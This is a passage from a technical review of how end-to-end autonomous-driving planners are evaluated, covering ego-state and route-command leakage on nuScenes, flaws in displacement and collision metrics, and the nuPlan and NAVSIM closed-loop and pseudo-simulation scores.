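One of AD-MLP's inputs, the route command, contains information about the trajectory the planner has to predict. On nuScenes, researchers usually compute this command from the recording of the same three seconds that the planner predicts. The command is "turn left" if the car ends up more than 2 metres to the left after three seconds, "turn right" if it ends up more than 2 metres to the right, and "go straight" otherwise.

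A navigation system would not give these commands. The car on the 200-metre bend moves 2.25 metres sideways in three seconds, so it gets a turn command even if there is no junction nearby. A car waiting at a red light to turn left gets a "go straight" command until it is about to move. When the command switches to "turn left", the planner, even if it has not detected the green light, can predict that the car will soon move.

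In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured how often the commands differ from real route instructions. They matched the recorded drives to a map and wrote an instruction for each junction, such as "Take a left at the T-junction". 44% of the usual left and right commands did not correspond to a turn at any junction.

However, the leak does not seem to explain much of the overall result. When Winter and colleagues replaced the usual commands with their junction instructions, their planner's error stayed at 0.33 metres with explicit ego state and at 0.47 metres without it. The command lowered AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres, but some of that gain is legitimate, since a real driver also knows the route. Even without the command, AD-MLP's error was slightly lower than VAD's.

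### Removing the recorded past

Another objection to AD-MLP is that its input includes the car's past path, which a human driver produced. In real use, that path would result from the planner's own decisions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path for this reason and because it might leak information about the correct future path. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the current ego state and the route command.

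Ego-MLP's average error was 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD. An even simpler baseline, which continues straight ahead at the current speed, had an error of 0.83 metres. Li and colleagues attribute these results largely to the nuScenes data, because the car is driving straight in 73.9% of it and usually only needs to keep doing the same thing there.

Li and colleagues also found that some camera-based planners received more ego state than their published descriptions suggested. UniAD and VAD first combine their camera images into a map-like overhead view, and the software for that step also takes in the car's speed and other motion data. The motion data makes almost no difference to object detection, which scores 41.6 with it and 41.3 without, but it makes a large difference to the planning error, as their main results table shows. The planning errors in the table are averaged over time.

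| Where the planner receives ego state | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.03 m | 1.25 m |
| When building the overhead view | 0.66 m | 0.72 m |
| When building the overhead view and when planning | 0.46 m | 0.37 m |

The 1.03 metres for UniAD in this table matches the earlier figure from Zhai and colleagues only by coincidence. Here it is the time-averaged error of a UniAD trained without ego state, while the earlier figure was the endpoint error of the standard model.

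In each column, the cameras and the planner's basic design stay the same. Adding ego state cuts UniAD's error by more than half and VAD's by 70%. One planner can therefore outperform another because it received more ego state, not because its design is better.

### Blank images and a false speed

Ego-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on nuScenes without cameras. To test whether VAD used its cameras, Li and colleagues took the trained model with ego state in its planner and changed its inputs one at a time.

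| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Simulated snow, fog, glare or rain | 0.44–0.45 m |
| Blank images from every camera | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD's detection of other vehicles scored zero, but its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the recorded one. Halving the speed input while keeping the images normal raised the error almost ninefold.

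When VAD is given half the car's actual speed, its errors are close to those of a planner that just multiplies speed by time. If the recorded cars travel at 5 metres per second on average and the simple planner is also given half the speed, its time-averaged errors at one, two and three seconds are 1.88, 3.13 and 4.38 metres. VAD's were 1.95, 3.20 and 4.41 metres.

The speed test would be weak evidence by itself, because real cars have reliable speedometers and even a good planner that relied on a false reading would miscalculate how far it would travel. The result is still worrying because VAD could have detected the false reading from its camera images, which show how quickly the street goes by, but it does not seem to have done so. Li and colleagues consider such sensitivity a considerable safety risk.

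More recent models also depend heavily on the speed given to them. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested general models that take images and text, and reports that a correct speed hint improved almost every model's prediction of the car's future speed. False hints pushed scores below those of random guessing, which suggests that the models relied on the hint without checking it against the images.

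### What the matching scores prove

Ego-MLP, a planner without vision, matched one of the leading models on nuScenes displacement error. A good score on this measure is therefore no evidence that a planner can perceive its surroundings.

A planner could understand the street perfectly and still score no better than Ego-MLP if most of the recordings show cars carrying on as before, so VAD's score does not show that it made no use of its cameras. The blank-image test is more direct evidence. Removing the images made little difference to VAD's displacement error, but it raised the collision rate at three seconds from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 plans to 62 out of 5,119.

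Some other camera models do get useful information from their images. When Li and colleagues trained VAD without ego state, blanking the images raised its error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. They also built a simple planner that received only the route command and a single set of camera images, with no ego state or earlier frames. Its error was 0.57 metres, well below the 0.83 metres of the baseline that is given the exact speed and drives straight on.

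The training process may explain why VAD made so little use of its cameras once it had ego state. When Li and colleagues added ego state to their simple planner, training converged much faster, and the planner's internal overhead view responded mostly to the area right around the car, and often behind it, instead of the road ahead. They suspect that ego state already predicted the path so well that the planner learned little from the images. The copycat policies learned the same kind of shortcut, but their failures were visible because they controlled a simulated body. Planners tested on nuScenes never control the car, so the test doesn't show whether the shortcut would make them fail at driving.

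### Whether the recordings are to blame

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* presents a camera-based planner called UAD and defends open-loop testing. It argues that the problems with such testing come from the test data and the metrics. It adds that open-loop tests run quickly, which speeds up development, and that their results look more informative when split by route command. The errors in those results follow the endpoint rule.

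| Route command | Test samples | UniAD | VAD | UAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5,309 | 0.98 m | 1.19 m | 0.84 m |
| Left | 301 | 1.48 m | 1.47 m | 1.39 m |
| Right | 409 | 1.27 m | 1.39 m | 1.16 m |
| All | 6,019 | 1.03 m | 1.22 m | 0.90 m |

All three planners do worse on turns, but turns make up only 12% of the samples. If UniAD halved its error on every turn, its overall score would improve by 0.08 metres. Slightly better predictions on straight roads can improve the score more.

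Li and colleagues have evidence that displacement error can also hide the benefits of vision. When they trained their simple planner to recognise lane and road markings as well, its average displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns were only about 13% of their test samples, so the fall in collisions is based on a few dozen colliding plans at most. Still, a benchmark that ranks planners by displacement error would have placed this version below the original.

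The defence is convincing about the mix of recordings, but the split by command does not show that turns test vision, because the table has no planner without cameras. Ego-MLP would probably do worse on turns too, and the gap between it and the camera planners would show how much vision contributes. Even in a turn, a planner given the turning rate and the leaked command may need very little visual input. Better recordings would also not solve the problem of compounding errors.

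The problem also appears outside nuScenes. Winter and colleagues recorded about 251 kilometres of urban driving. On their validation scenes, a constant-speed baseline had an error of 0.52 metres, while their planner had an error of 0.34 metres without explicit ego state and 0.22 metres with it. However, they report that on viewing the plans, they sometimes preferred those made without explicit ego state.

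### nuScenes scores in 2026

Researchers still report displacement error on nuScenes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason before they act, lists errors of 0.22 to 0.65 metres for recent models, though not all were calculated under the same scoring rule. Some differences between new models are tiny. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) reports an error of 0.296 metres, 6 millimetres less than an earlier planner's 0.302. Under the endpoint rule, the same model's error is 0.584 metres.

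Some papers now print the trivial baselines next to their own results. Winter and colleagues do so for planners built on language models, with these time-averaged errors:

| Planner | Explicit ego state | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Ego-MLP | Yes | 0.32 m |
| OpenDriveVLA-3B | Yes | 0.33 m |
| GridDriver | Yes | 0.33 m |
| GridDriver | No | 0.47 m |

Two language-model planners that receive images from six cameras or similar input thus have an error one centimetre higher than a small network that receives no such input. The baselines' errors differ from those in Li and colleagues (0.61 against 0.83 metres for constant speed), partly because Winter and colleagues count missing future positions as zero error. Their comparison also includes one planner with a reported error of 0.06 metres, but they could not verify that it was scored in an equivalent way.

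Classical planning methods also benefit from ego state. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) found that a textbook method that picks from candidate paths along a reference line had an error of 0.735 metres on UniAD's measure, compared with 0.947 metres for UniAD's own planner. The paper attributes part of this advantage to textbook planners starting from the measured speed and acceleration.

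Other researchers have changed which results they emphasise. *VLGA* (2026) focuses on results without ego state, on the grounds that "ego-state leakage" dominates the others. *MOVER* also presents the version without direct ego state as its main result, and reports its errors under both averaging rules. *PrismAD* (2026) reports a separate score for turns and adds a closed-loop test.

But "without ego state" often means only that the final planning stage does not receive the car's motion data. In both GridDriver and MOVER, these data still enter the software that builds the overhead view. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding motion data at that stage alone cut UniAD's error from 1.03 to 0.66 metres, so the GridDriver and MOVER results do not measure what the cameras contribute.

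MOVER's time-averaged error is 0.28 metres without direct ego state and 0.24 with it, both lower than Ego-MLP's 0.35. Its cameras may well account for some of the difference, although AD-MLP reached 0.29 without cameras. Blanking MOVER's images, as Li and colleagues did with VAD's, would test the cameras' contribution more directly than another comparison of displacement errors.

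## When one recorded path is the only right answer

Displacement error treats the recorded path as the only correct answer. A plan scores worse the farther it is from that path, whether or not the deviation is dangerous.

### A lane change and a clipped kerb

Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction, each 3.5 metres wide. In the recording, a car 1.8 metres wide drives down the middle of the right-hand lane, which is next to the kerb, at a steady 10 metres per second. The left-hand lane is empty. Three plans match the driver's speed but steer differently.

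| Plan | Sideways distance after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Average error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into the left lane | 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 m | 2.0 m | Safe lane change |
| Drifts right | 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 35 cm over the kerb |
| Drifts left | 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 35 cm into an empty lane |

The safe lane change has 2.5 times the error of the plan that hits the kerb. The two drifting plans have the same error because displacement error ignores direction. *CodeWAM* (2026), a paper on a new driving model, still reports displacement error on nuScenes, but describes it as agreement with recorded motion, not as a measure of driving quality.

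Guan and colleagues note that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives, especially where a traffic situation could develop in several ways. Suppose a car has broken down in the middle lane of three. Half of all drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, each moving 3.5 metres sideways. A plan to pass on the left matches half the recordings and is 7 metres off in the rest, so its average error is 3.5 metres. A plan to drive straight into the broken-down car is always 3.5 metres off, so it has the same average error. The crash plan has a lower mean squared error, at 12.25 square metres against 24.5 for passing on the left. A policy trained on squared error would learn to drive into the car if nothing in its input showed which side the driver was about to choose.

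### Collisions that never happened

The collision rate on nuScenes covers only vehicles and pedestrians, so the plan that mounts the kerb still passes.

The collision rate can also include false collisions. The scoring code that Zhai and colleagues used counts a collision when two objects share a half-metre grid square. Suppose the facing sides of the tested car and a parked car are 2.15 and 2.35 metres from the edge of the grid. The cars are 20 centimetres apart, but both sides fall in the square from 2.0 to 2.5 metres, so the code counts a collision. With 0.1-metre squares, there would be a free square between them.

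This rounding caused false collisions on about 2% of the human drivers' own paths. The share rose to 3.0% when Zhai and colleagues enlarged the squares to 0.6 metres, and it was 4.8% on the training scenes.

Li and colleagues reduced the squares to 0.1 metres and corrected two other defects. One was that the usual code keeps the car's outline pointing in its starting direction throughout the plan. When a car 4.5 metres long has turned by 30 degrees, its nose is 2.25 × sin 30° = 1.1 metres further to the side than in that outline, so the code can miss real collisions and report false ones on turns. Li and colleagues instead estimate the car's direction from the planned path.

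The other defect is in the averaging. For a plan with N time steps, the usual code calculates

collision rate = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N) / N,

where Iᵢ is 1 if the car overlaps another road user at step i and 0 otherwise. A plan that hits a car only at the last of six steps therefore counts as a sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues count it as a whole one.

These choices make collision rates hard to compare across papers. Zhai and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report a displacement error of 0.37 metres for VAD, but one comparison gives a collision rate of 0.14% and the other gives 0.33%. Researchers still have to choose between versions of these measures. *PrismAD*, for example, takes its displacement measure from VAD and its collision measure from another planner, SparseDrive.

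Some false collisions remain even with these corrections, because a recorded car cannot brake when the plan slows down earlier than the human driver did.

Sometimes the reference path is wrong. Frames from the last three seconds of a nuScenes recording are followed by less than three seconds of recorded driving. Researchers usually leave out the missing part, but Li and colleagues report that the code for ST-P3, an earlier planner often used as a baseline, filled it with positions from other scenes.

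### Curb collision rate

Li and colleagues introduced the curb collision rate, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, to catch errors like the one in the two-lane example. They mark the road boundaries on a grid of 0.1-metre squares and check whether the car would touch them if it followed the plan. The table shows their results for four planners, averaged over one, two and three seconds.

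| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions with road users | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, which has no view of the road, has the lowest displacement error of the four, but its plans leave the road more often than UniAD's and VAD's. At three seconds, 6.60% of its plans collide with a curb (about 338 of 5,119), compared with 5.06% of VAD's (about 259). UniAD has almost twice Ego-MLP's displacement error but the fewest curb collisions.

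Li and colleagues' simple camera planner shows the same conflict. Training it to recognise lane and road markings raised its displacement error but lowered its curb collision rate from 4.26% to 2.60%.

An optional step in UniAD's software shows how improving one measure can make another worse. After the network has planned a path, this step moves the path away from squares occupied by other road users, but it ignores the edge of the road. Li and colleagues ran UniAD with and without this step.

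| UniAD | Displacement error | Collisions with road users | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra step | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| With the extra step | 0.77 m | 0.51% | 7.83% |

For every 1,000 plans, the step prevents about one collision with a road user and adds about 61 collisions with curbs. In one scene, it steered the car away from the oncoming lane and into the edge of the road. Counting only collisions with road users would make the step look like an improvement.

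The curb collision rate also has weaknesses. Cars can legitimately cross some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes, and a few human drivers did. The metric also favors staying still, since a stationary car can hardly hit a curb. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and its curb collision rate halved to 1.23%, although its displacement error rose sharply.

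An average over all scenes can also hide a failure on turns. Blanking the cameras of a VAD trained without ego state left its curb collision rate almost unchanged, at 3.81% instead of 3.82%. On turns, however, the rate rose from 9.13% to 17.6%, while on straight roads it fell from 3.05% to 1.69%. (The table in the paper has the headings for turns and straight roads the wrong way round, as its text and the shares of the two kinds of scene show.)

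### The two nuPlan scores

Counting curb collisions is still an open-loop test, because no car carries out the plans. To find out whether matching a human driver goes with good driving, researchers need to run the same planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that allows this. It contains 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and software that can replay or simulate a scene. Planners usually receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the benchmark tests planning separately from vision.

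Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan to compare simple rule-based planners with learned ones. They explain the scores in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and the planner must output a path for the next eight seconds.

In the open-loop test, the car repeats the human's drive. Once a second, the software compares the planned path with the human's over the next 3, 5 and 8 seconds. It measures the average and final distance between the two paths, and the average and final difference in heading. Each error becomes a score between 0 and 1:

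score = max(0, 1 − error/limit),

where the limit is 8 metres for distances and 0.8 radians (46 degrees) for headings. The open-loop score for a scene is then

M × (average distance + final distance + 2 × average heading + 2 × final heading) / 6,

where each term is the score for that error. M is 0 if more than 30% of the plans are misses, and 1 otherwise. A plan is a miss if it strays more than 6 metres from the human's path within three seconds, 8 metres within five or 16 metres within eight.

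In the closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plans. Other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or react to the car. The score for a scene is

C × A × D × P × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

C is 0 after a collision with a road user that the planner should have prevented, and ½ after hitting a single object such as a traffic cone. A is 0 if the car leaves the road, D is 0 or ½ if it drives against traffic, and P is 0 if it covers less than 20% of the distance the human drove. If another car hits the planner's car from behind, the collision usually does not count against the planner, because a replayed car cannot brake.

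The closed-loop score uses the human's drive only to measure progress, so changing lanes doesn't lower the score by itself. In the two-lane example, a plan that completes the lane change after three seconds and then stays in the new lane has an open-loop score of about 85 out of 100. The plan that drifts over the kerb and stays there scores about 95. When a simulated car drives these paths, the lane change can score 100, but the path over the kerb scores 0 because the benchmark allows the car to be no more than 30 centimetres off the road, according to its documentation, Motional's *nuplan-devkit*.

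### IDM, a rule for following traffic

The simplest serious planner in the comparison follows the centre line of its lane and adjusts its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced IDM as a model of single-lane traffic that could explain congestion on German motorways. It calculates the car's acceleration as

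a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²), with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The car's speed is v, its desired speed is v₀ (usually the speed limit), s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is how much faster the car is than that vehicle. The desired gap s* is at least s₀ = 1 metre, its value when both vehicles are stationary. It grows by the distance the car travels in T = 1.5 seconds, and grows further if the car is catching up. The maximum acceleration is a = 1 metre per second squared, and b = 3 metres per second squared is a limit for braking.

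Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second where the limit is 15, and is 20 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 8. The desired gap is 1 + 15 + 20/(2√3) = 21.8 metres. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 1.18 = −0.38 metres per second squared, so the car slows gently.

IDM drives fairly well but predicts human drivers poorly. Dauner and colleagues report an open-loop score of 38 and closed-loop scores of 76 to 77, depending on whether the other vehicles react.

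An empty road shows why IDM's open-loop score is so low. If the human cruises at 10 metres per second where the limit is 15, IDM plans to speed up. Its planned position is 3.3 metres ahead of the human's after three seconds, 8.5 after five and 19.3 after eight, which counts as a miss at the two longer horizons. If the plan misses for more than 30% of the scene, the open-loop score is 0, even though the car never breaks the speed limit.

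### PDM-Open and PDM-Closed

Dauner and colleagues then built one planner for each test. PDM-Open is a small network much like AD-MLP. It receives the car's motion over the past two seconds and the next 120 metres of the centre line, but no information about other road users or traffic lights. AD-MLP did not need a centre line on nuScenes, but planning eight seconds ahead requires information about where the road bends.

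PDM-Closed has no learned parts. It plans in these steps:

1. It finds a route on the map and predicts where nearby road users will go.
2. It generates 15 candidate paths, using three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side) and five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. IDM controls the speed on each path.
3. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores the result for collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic, progress, time to collision and comfort.
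4. It chooses the best path and extends it to eight seconds. If it expects a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The table gives the scores over 1,118 scenes of 14 types. GC-PGP is a learned planner that predicts paths through a network of lanes, and PDM-Hybrid combines the two designs. Each closed-loop range covers results with both replayed and reactive traffic.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop scores |
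|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76–77 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55–59 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50–54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92–93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92–93 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop scores. It cannot detect a car stopped in front of it. This matters little in open loop because the human driver has usually already started to brake, and the network only has to continue that motion.

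Changing a single planner can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues added past motion to a learned planner's inputs, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38. The copycat policies described earlier had the same fault.

Something similar happened when Dauner and colleagues modified GC-PGP to output the average of its predicted paths instead of picking one. The open-loop score rose from 83 to 84, but the closed-loop scores fell from 55 to 49 and from 59 to 50. Averaging could cause this by steering the car between two sensible paths, as in the broken-down car example, but that may not be the reason here, because they had found that GC-PGP's paths did not describe clearly different manoeuvres.

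### PDM-Hybrid

If a planner's open-loop score depends mostly on parts of the plan that the car never carries out, researchers should be able to raise the score without changing how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid does this by keeping the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and using a small network trained on human driving to correct the later points.

The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop scores stayed at 92 to 93. In simulation, the planner replaces each plan long before the car reaches the corrected points, so the corrections barely affect the driving.

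PDM-Hybrid therefore shows that a planner can score well on both tests without either ability supporting the other. One component drives the car and another predicts what a human would do later. Dauner and colleagues conclude that these are separate tasks. They used an earlier version of the same combination to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the open-loop and closed-loop scores.

### How general is the conflict?

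The negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores in this comparison depends partly on which planners are included. The rank correlation is −0.8 for IDM, GC-PGP, PDM-Open and PDM-Closed, but weakens to about −0.4 when PDM-Hybrid is added. PDM-Open and PDM-Closed are also extreme cases, since each was designed for one of the tests.

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a different set of planners, with scores from 0 to 1.

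| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster Planner (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Here the rank correlation is +0.4. Four planners are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but IDM again drives much better than its open-loop score suggests. Its advantage also varies by situation. In lane changes with replayed traffic, IDM, which only follows its route's centre line, scored 0.61, while UrbanDriver scored 0.81.

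The challenge results are weak evidence of a conflict too. Of the four highest-placed teams, the winners had the lowest open-loop score and the highest closed-loop scores. But the ranking used the average of all the scores, so a team with a low open-loop score could only reach the top four by doing very well in closed loop. Selecting teams this way can by itself create a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores.

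The open-loop and closed-loop scores of a single design can rise and fall together. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas data and tested it in all four cities. They call the relationship between the two scores relatively weak, because the gap was much larger in Las Vegas than elsewhere. Still, the cities ranked in the same order on both kinds of test: Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, then Singapore, where cars drive on the left. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites a study by the robotaxi company Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as researchers gave one family of models more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

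The eight-second horizon accounts for much of the difference on nuPlan. If the test compared only the first two seconds, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid would have identical open-loop scores. IDM's path on the empty road is still within the limit at three seconds and becomes a miss only later. A shorter horizon would penalise fewer legitimate choices of speed, but it would also make the test easier for planners that just continue the car's current motion, as happens on nuScenes.

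PDM-Closed's closed-loop result also needs some caution, because the planner chooses its path with nearly the same rule nuPlan uses to score it. Dauner and colleagues gave the shared measures the same weights and copied the benchmark's model of how the car follows a path. PDM-Closed can therefore test 15 paths and submit the one with the highest predicted score. Its scores of 92 to 93 show that it is good at what nuPlan measures, but its lead might be smaller under a different scoring rule.

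This similarity cannot explain IDM's result, since IDM does not use the scoring rule. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, where the other vehicles also follow IDM. That advantage does not explain the result either, since IDM's score is almost the same when those vehicles replay recorded motion.

A more general concern is that nuPlan rewards cautious driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that a planner may score better by avoiding collisions and staying on the road than by driving more like a person. Progress makes up only 5 of the 16 points in the weighted average, so a slow car can still score well. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later version of the benchmark with different reactive traffic, makes this harder by also measuring the share of scenes in which a planner scores above 0.5 on every core metric, including safety, comfort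 and efficiency.

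## Scoring a plan by simulating its outcome

nuPlan simulates traffic but not camera images, so it cannot test camera-based planners in closed loop. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores such planners by a similar rule without generating new images. It simulates the outcome of a single plan instead of a whole drive.

### One frame, one plan

NAVSIM tests a planner on each scene in five steps:

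1. The planner receives real recorded sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command. It can also use three earlier frames, which cover the previous 1.5 seconds.
2. It outputs a path for the next four seconds and cannot change it afterwards.
3. A simulated car follows the path on a map seen from above. Ten times a second, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration, and a simple model of vehicle motion updates the car's position.
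4. The other road users, which are boxes on the same map, repeat their recorded motion.
5. The software calculates a score from collisions, road edges, progress and comfort.

The route command comes from the map, so it doesn't reveal the path the planner is supposed to predict, as it does on nuScenes, where the command is derived from the human driver's later path.

Some papers call this test "pseudo closed-loop" because it simulates an outcome. It is still an open-loop test, since the planner never receives the results of its plan. Its scoring differs from displacement error in that a safe lane change can get full marks even if the human driver stayed in lane.

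### The PDM Score

The benchmark's main measure is the PDM Score, named after the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed, which ranks its own candidate paths in much the same way. The score for a scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
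- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far PDM-Closed could safely have gone. It cannot exceed 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever about to hit something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or jerks too hard, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose PDM-Closed could safely cover 30 metres in a scene. A planner's car covers 24 metres, keeps its distance from other vehicles and drives smoothly. Its progress is 24/30 = 0.8, so its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. In a second scene, the car covers the full distance but cuts a corner and leaves the road, so DAC is 0 and the whole score is 0.

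A car that stands still on a clear road, without endangering anybody, gets a PDM Score of (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.583. Its nuPlan closed-loop score would be 0, because it has covered less than 20% of the human's distance. The PDM Score has no such minimum and omits nuPlan's terms for speeding and driving against traffic. Neither score measures whether the car stops at red lights.

### Removing the easy scenes

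The benchmark's recordings come from OpenScene, a 120-hour version of the nuPlan data. As on nuScenes, most of the driving is easy. A baseline that keeps its current speed and heading scored 79% on the full data, compared with 91% for the human drivers.

The researchers therefore removed every scene where this constant-velocity baseline scored above 0.8. They also removed scenes where the human scored below 0.8, since these often contained labelling errors or had no acceptable solution. On the remaining scenes, the baseline scored 22% and the human 95%. About 103,000 scenes are for training and 12,000 for testing.

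The filter directly causes part of this contrast. It removes every scene in which the baseline scores above 0.8. It also removes scenes in which the human caused a crash, left the road or failed the time-to-collision check, because each of these limits the human's score to 0.583 or less. The points the human still loses are almost all for progress, and PDM-Closed usually gets further.

A planner that was not used in the filtering is a better check on whether the test requires vision. *NAVSIM* includes a small network that receives only the ego state and the route command, much like Ego-MLP. The table compares it with several planners on the test scenes. TransFuser, a planner from CARLA research, combines cameras with a laser scanner, and LTF is a version without the scanner.

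| Planner | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Ego-state network | 93.0 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| LTF | 97.4 | 92.8 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
| TransFuser | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The ego-state network scores about 18 points lower than the planners that use cameras, whereas on nuScenes it would have been level with them. It leaves the road in 22.7% of scenes, compared with 8.1% for UniAD. TransFuser also depends much less on ego state than VAD did on nuScenes. Its score fell only to 81.8 without speed and acceleration.

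Small differences in PDM Score mean little. Three training runs of TransFuser scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so the 0.6-point difference between UniAD and TransFuser could be due to chance.

By January 2026, the best planners had almost reached the human score. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR. DrivoR scores higher than the human on progress, 91.6 to 87.5, but loses points by leaving the road in 0.8% of scenes, or about 100 of the 12,000.

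DrivoR also learns the scoring rule directly. It generates several paths, predicts each part of the PDM Score for every path, and picks the one with the highest predicted total. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge did something similar. Both results warrant the same caution as PDM-Closed's on nuPlan.

### Agreement with nuPlan's closed-loop score

To test whether the PDM Score predicts closed-loop results, the researchers ran 151 planners in nuPlan, 37 of them rule-based and 114 learned. They compared each planner's closed-loop score over 15-second drives with its PDM Score and with nuPlan's older open-loop score, which is based on distance from the human's path. The PDM Score correlated more strongly with closed-loop results than the older score did for all five types of planner in the study.

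Shortening the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4, the length of a NAVSIM plan, raised the correlation further. Having the planner replan twice a second instead of ten times also raised it, as did simulating longer plans for the PDM Score. All three changes make the two tests more alike. Replacing the replayed traffic with reactive traffic in the closed-loop test made little difference.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The PDM Score reuses much of nuPlan's closed-loop formula, so some agreement is expected. Also, NAVSIM is meant for camera-based planners, but none of the 151 planners used cameras, since nuPlan cannot simulate them. *NAVSIM* warns that a high PDM Score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, and recommends testing in CARLA as well.

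### Views from beside the path

The first version of NAVSIM starts every plan from a position that a human driver reached, so it cannot test recovery from a mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage that starts from other positions. This resembles the side-camera frames in Codevilla and colleagues' study, but the new images show the street from where the car might be four seconds later.

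The researchers prepare these images before they test any planner. They take the human driver's position after four seconds and mark points around it, every half metre sideways (up to 2 metres on each side) and every 5 metres along the road. They build a 3D model of the street from the recording and render what the cameras would see at each point. They also give each point a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from similar human driving. They discard points where the car would already be breaking a rule, such as by being off the road.

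In the first stage of the test, the planner makes a plan from the real frame, and a simulated car follows it for four seconds. This gives a score s₁ and an end position. Other vehicles now react to the car, using the Intelligent Driver Model. In the second stage, the planner makes a new plan from each rendered view. Views near the end position count for more, with weights

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance from the view to the end position and σ² is 0.1. The weighted average of the second-stage scores is s₂, and the final score is s₁ × s₂.

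Suppose the first plan scores 0.917 and ends 0.1 metres from one view and 0.4 metres from another, with all other views much further away. With distances in metres, the two weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68% and 32% of the total. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer view but 0 from the other because it drives off the road, s₂ is 0.61 and the final score is 0.917 × 0.61 = 0.56. The first version would have given this planner 0.917.

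The method is still an approximation. The weights always add up to 100%, so the nearest view determines most of s₂ even if the car ends 2 metres away from it. The planner also makes only two plans in a row, which leaves errors little time to accumulate.

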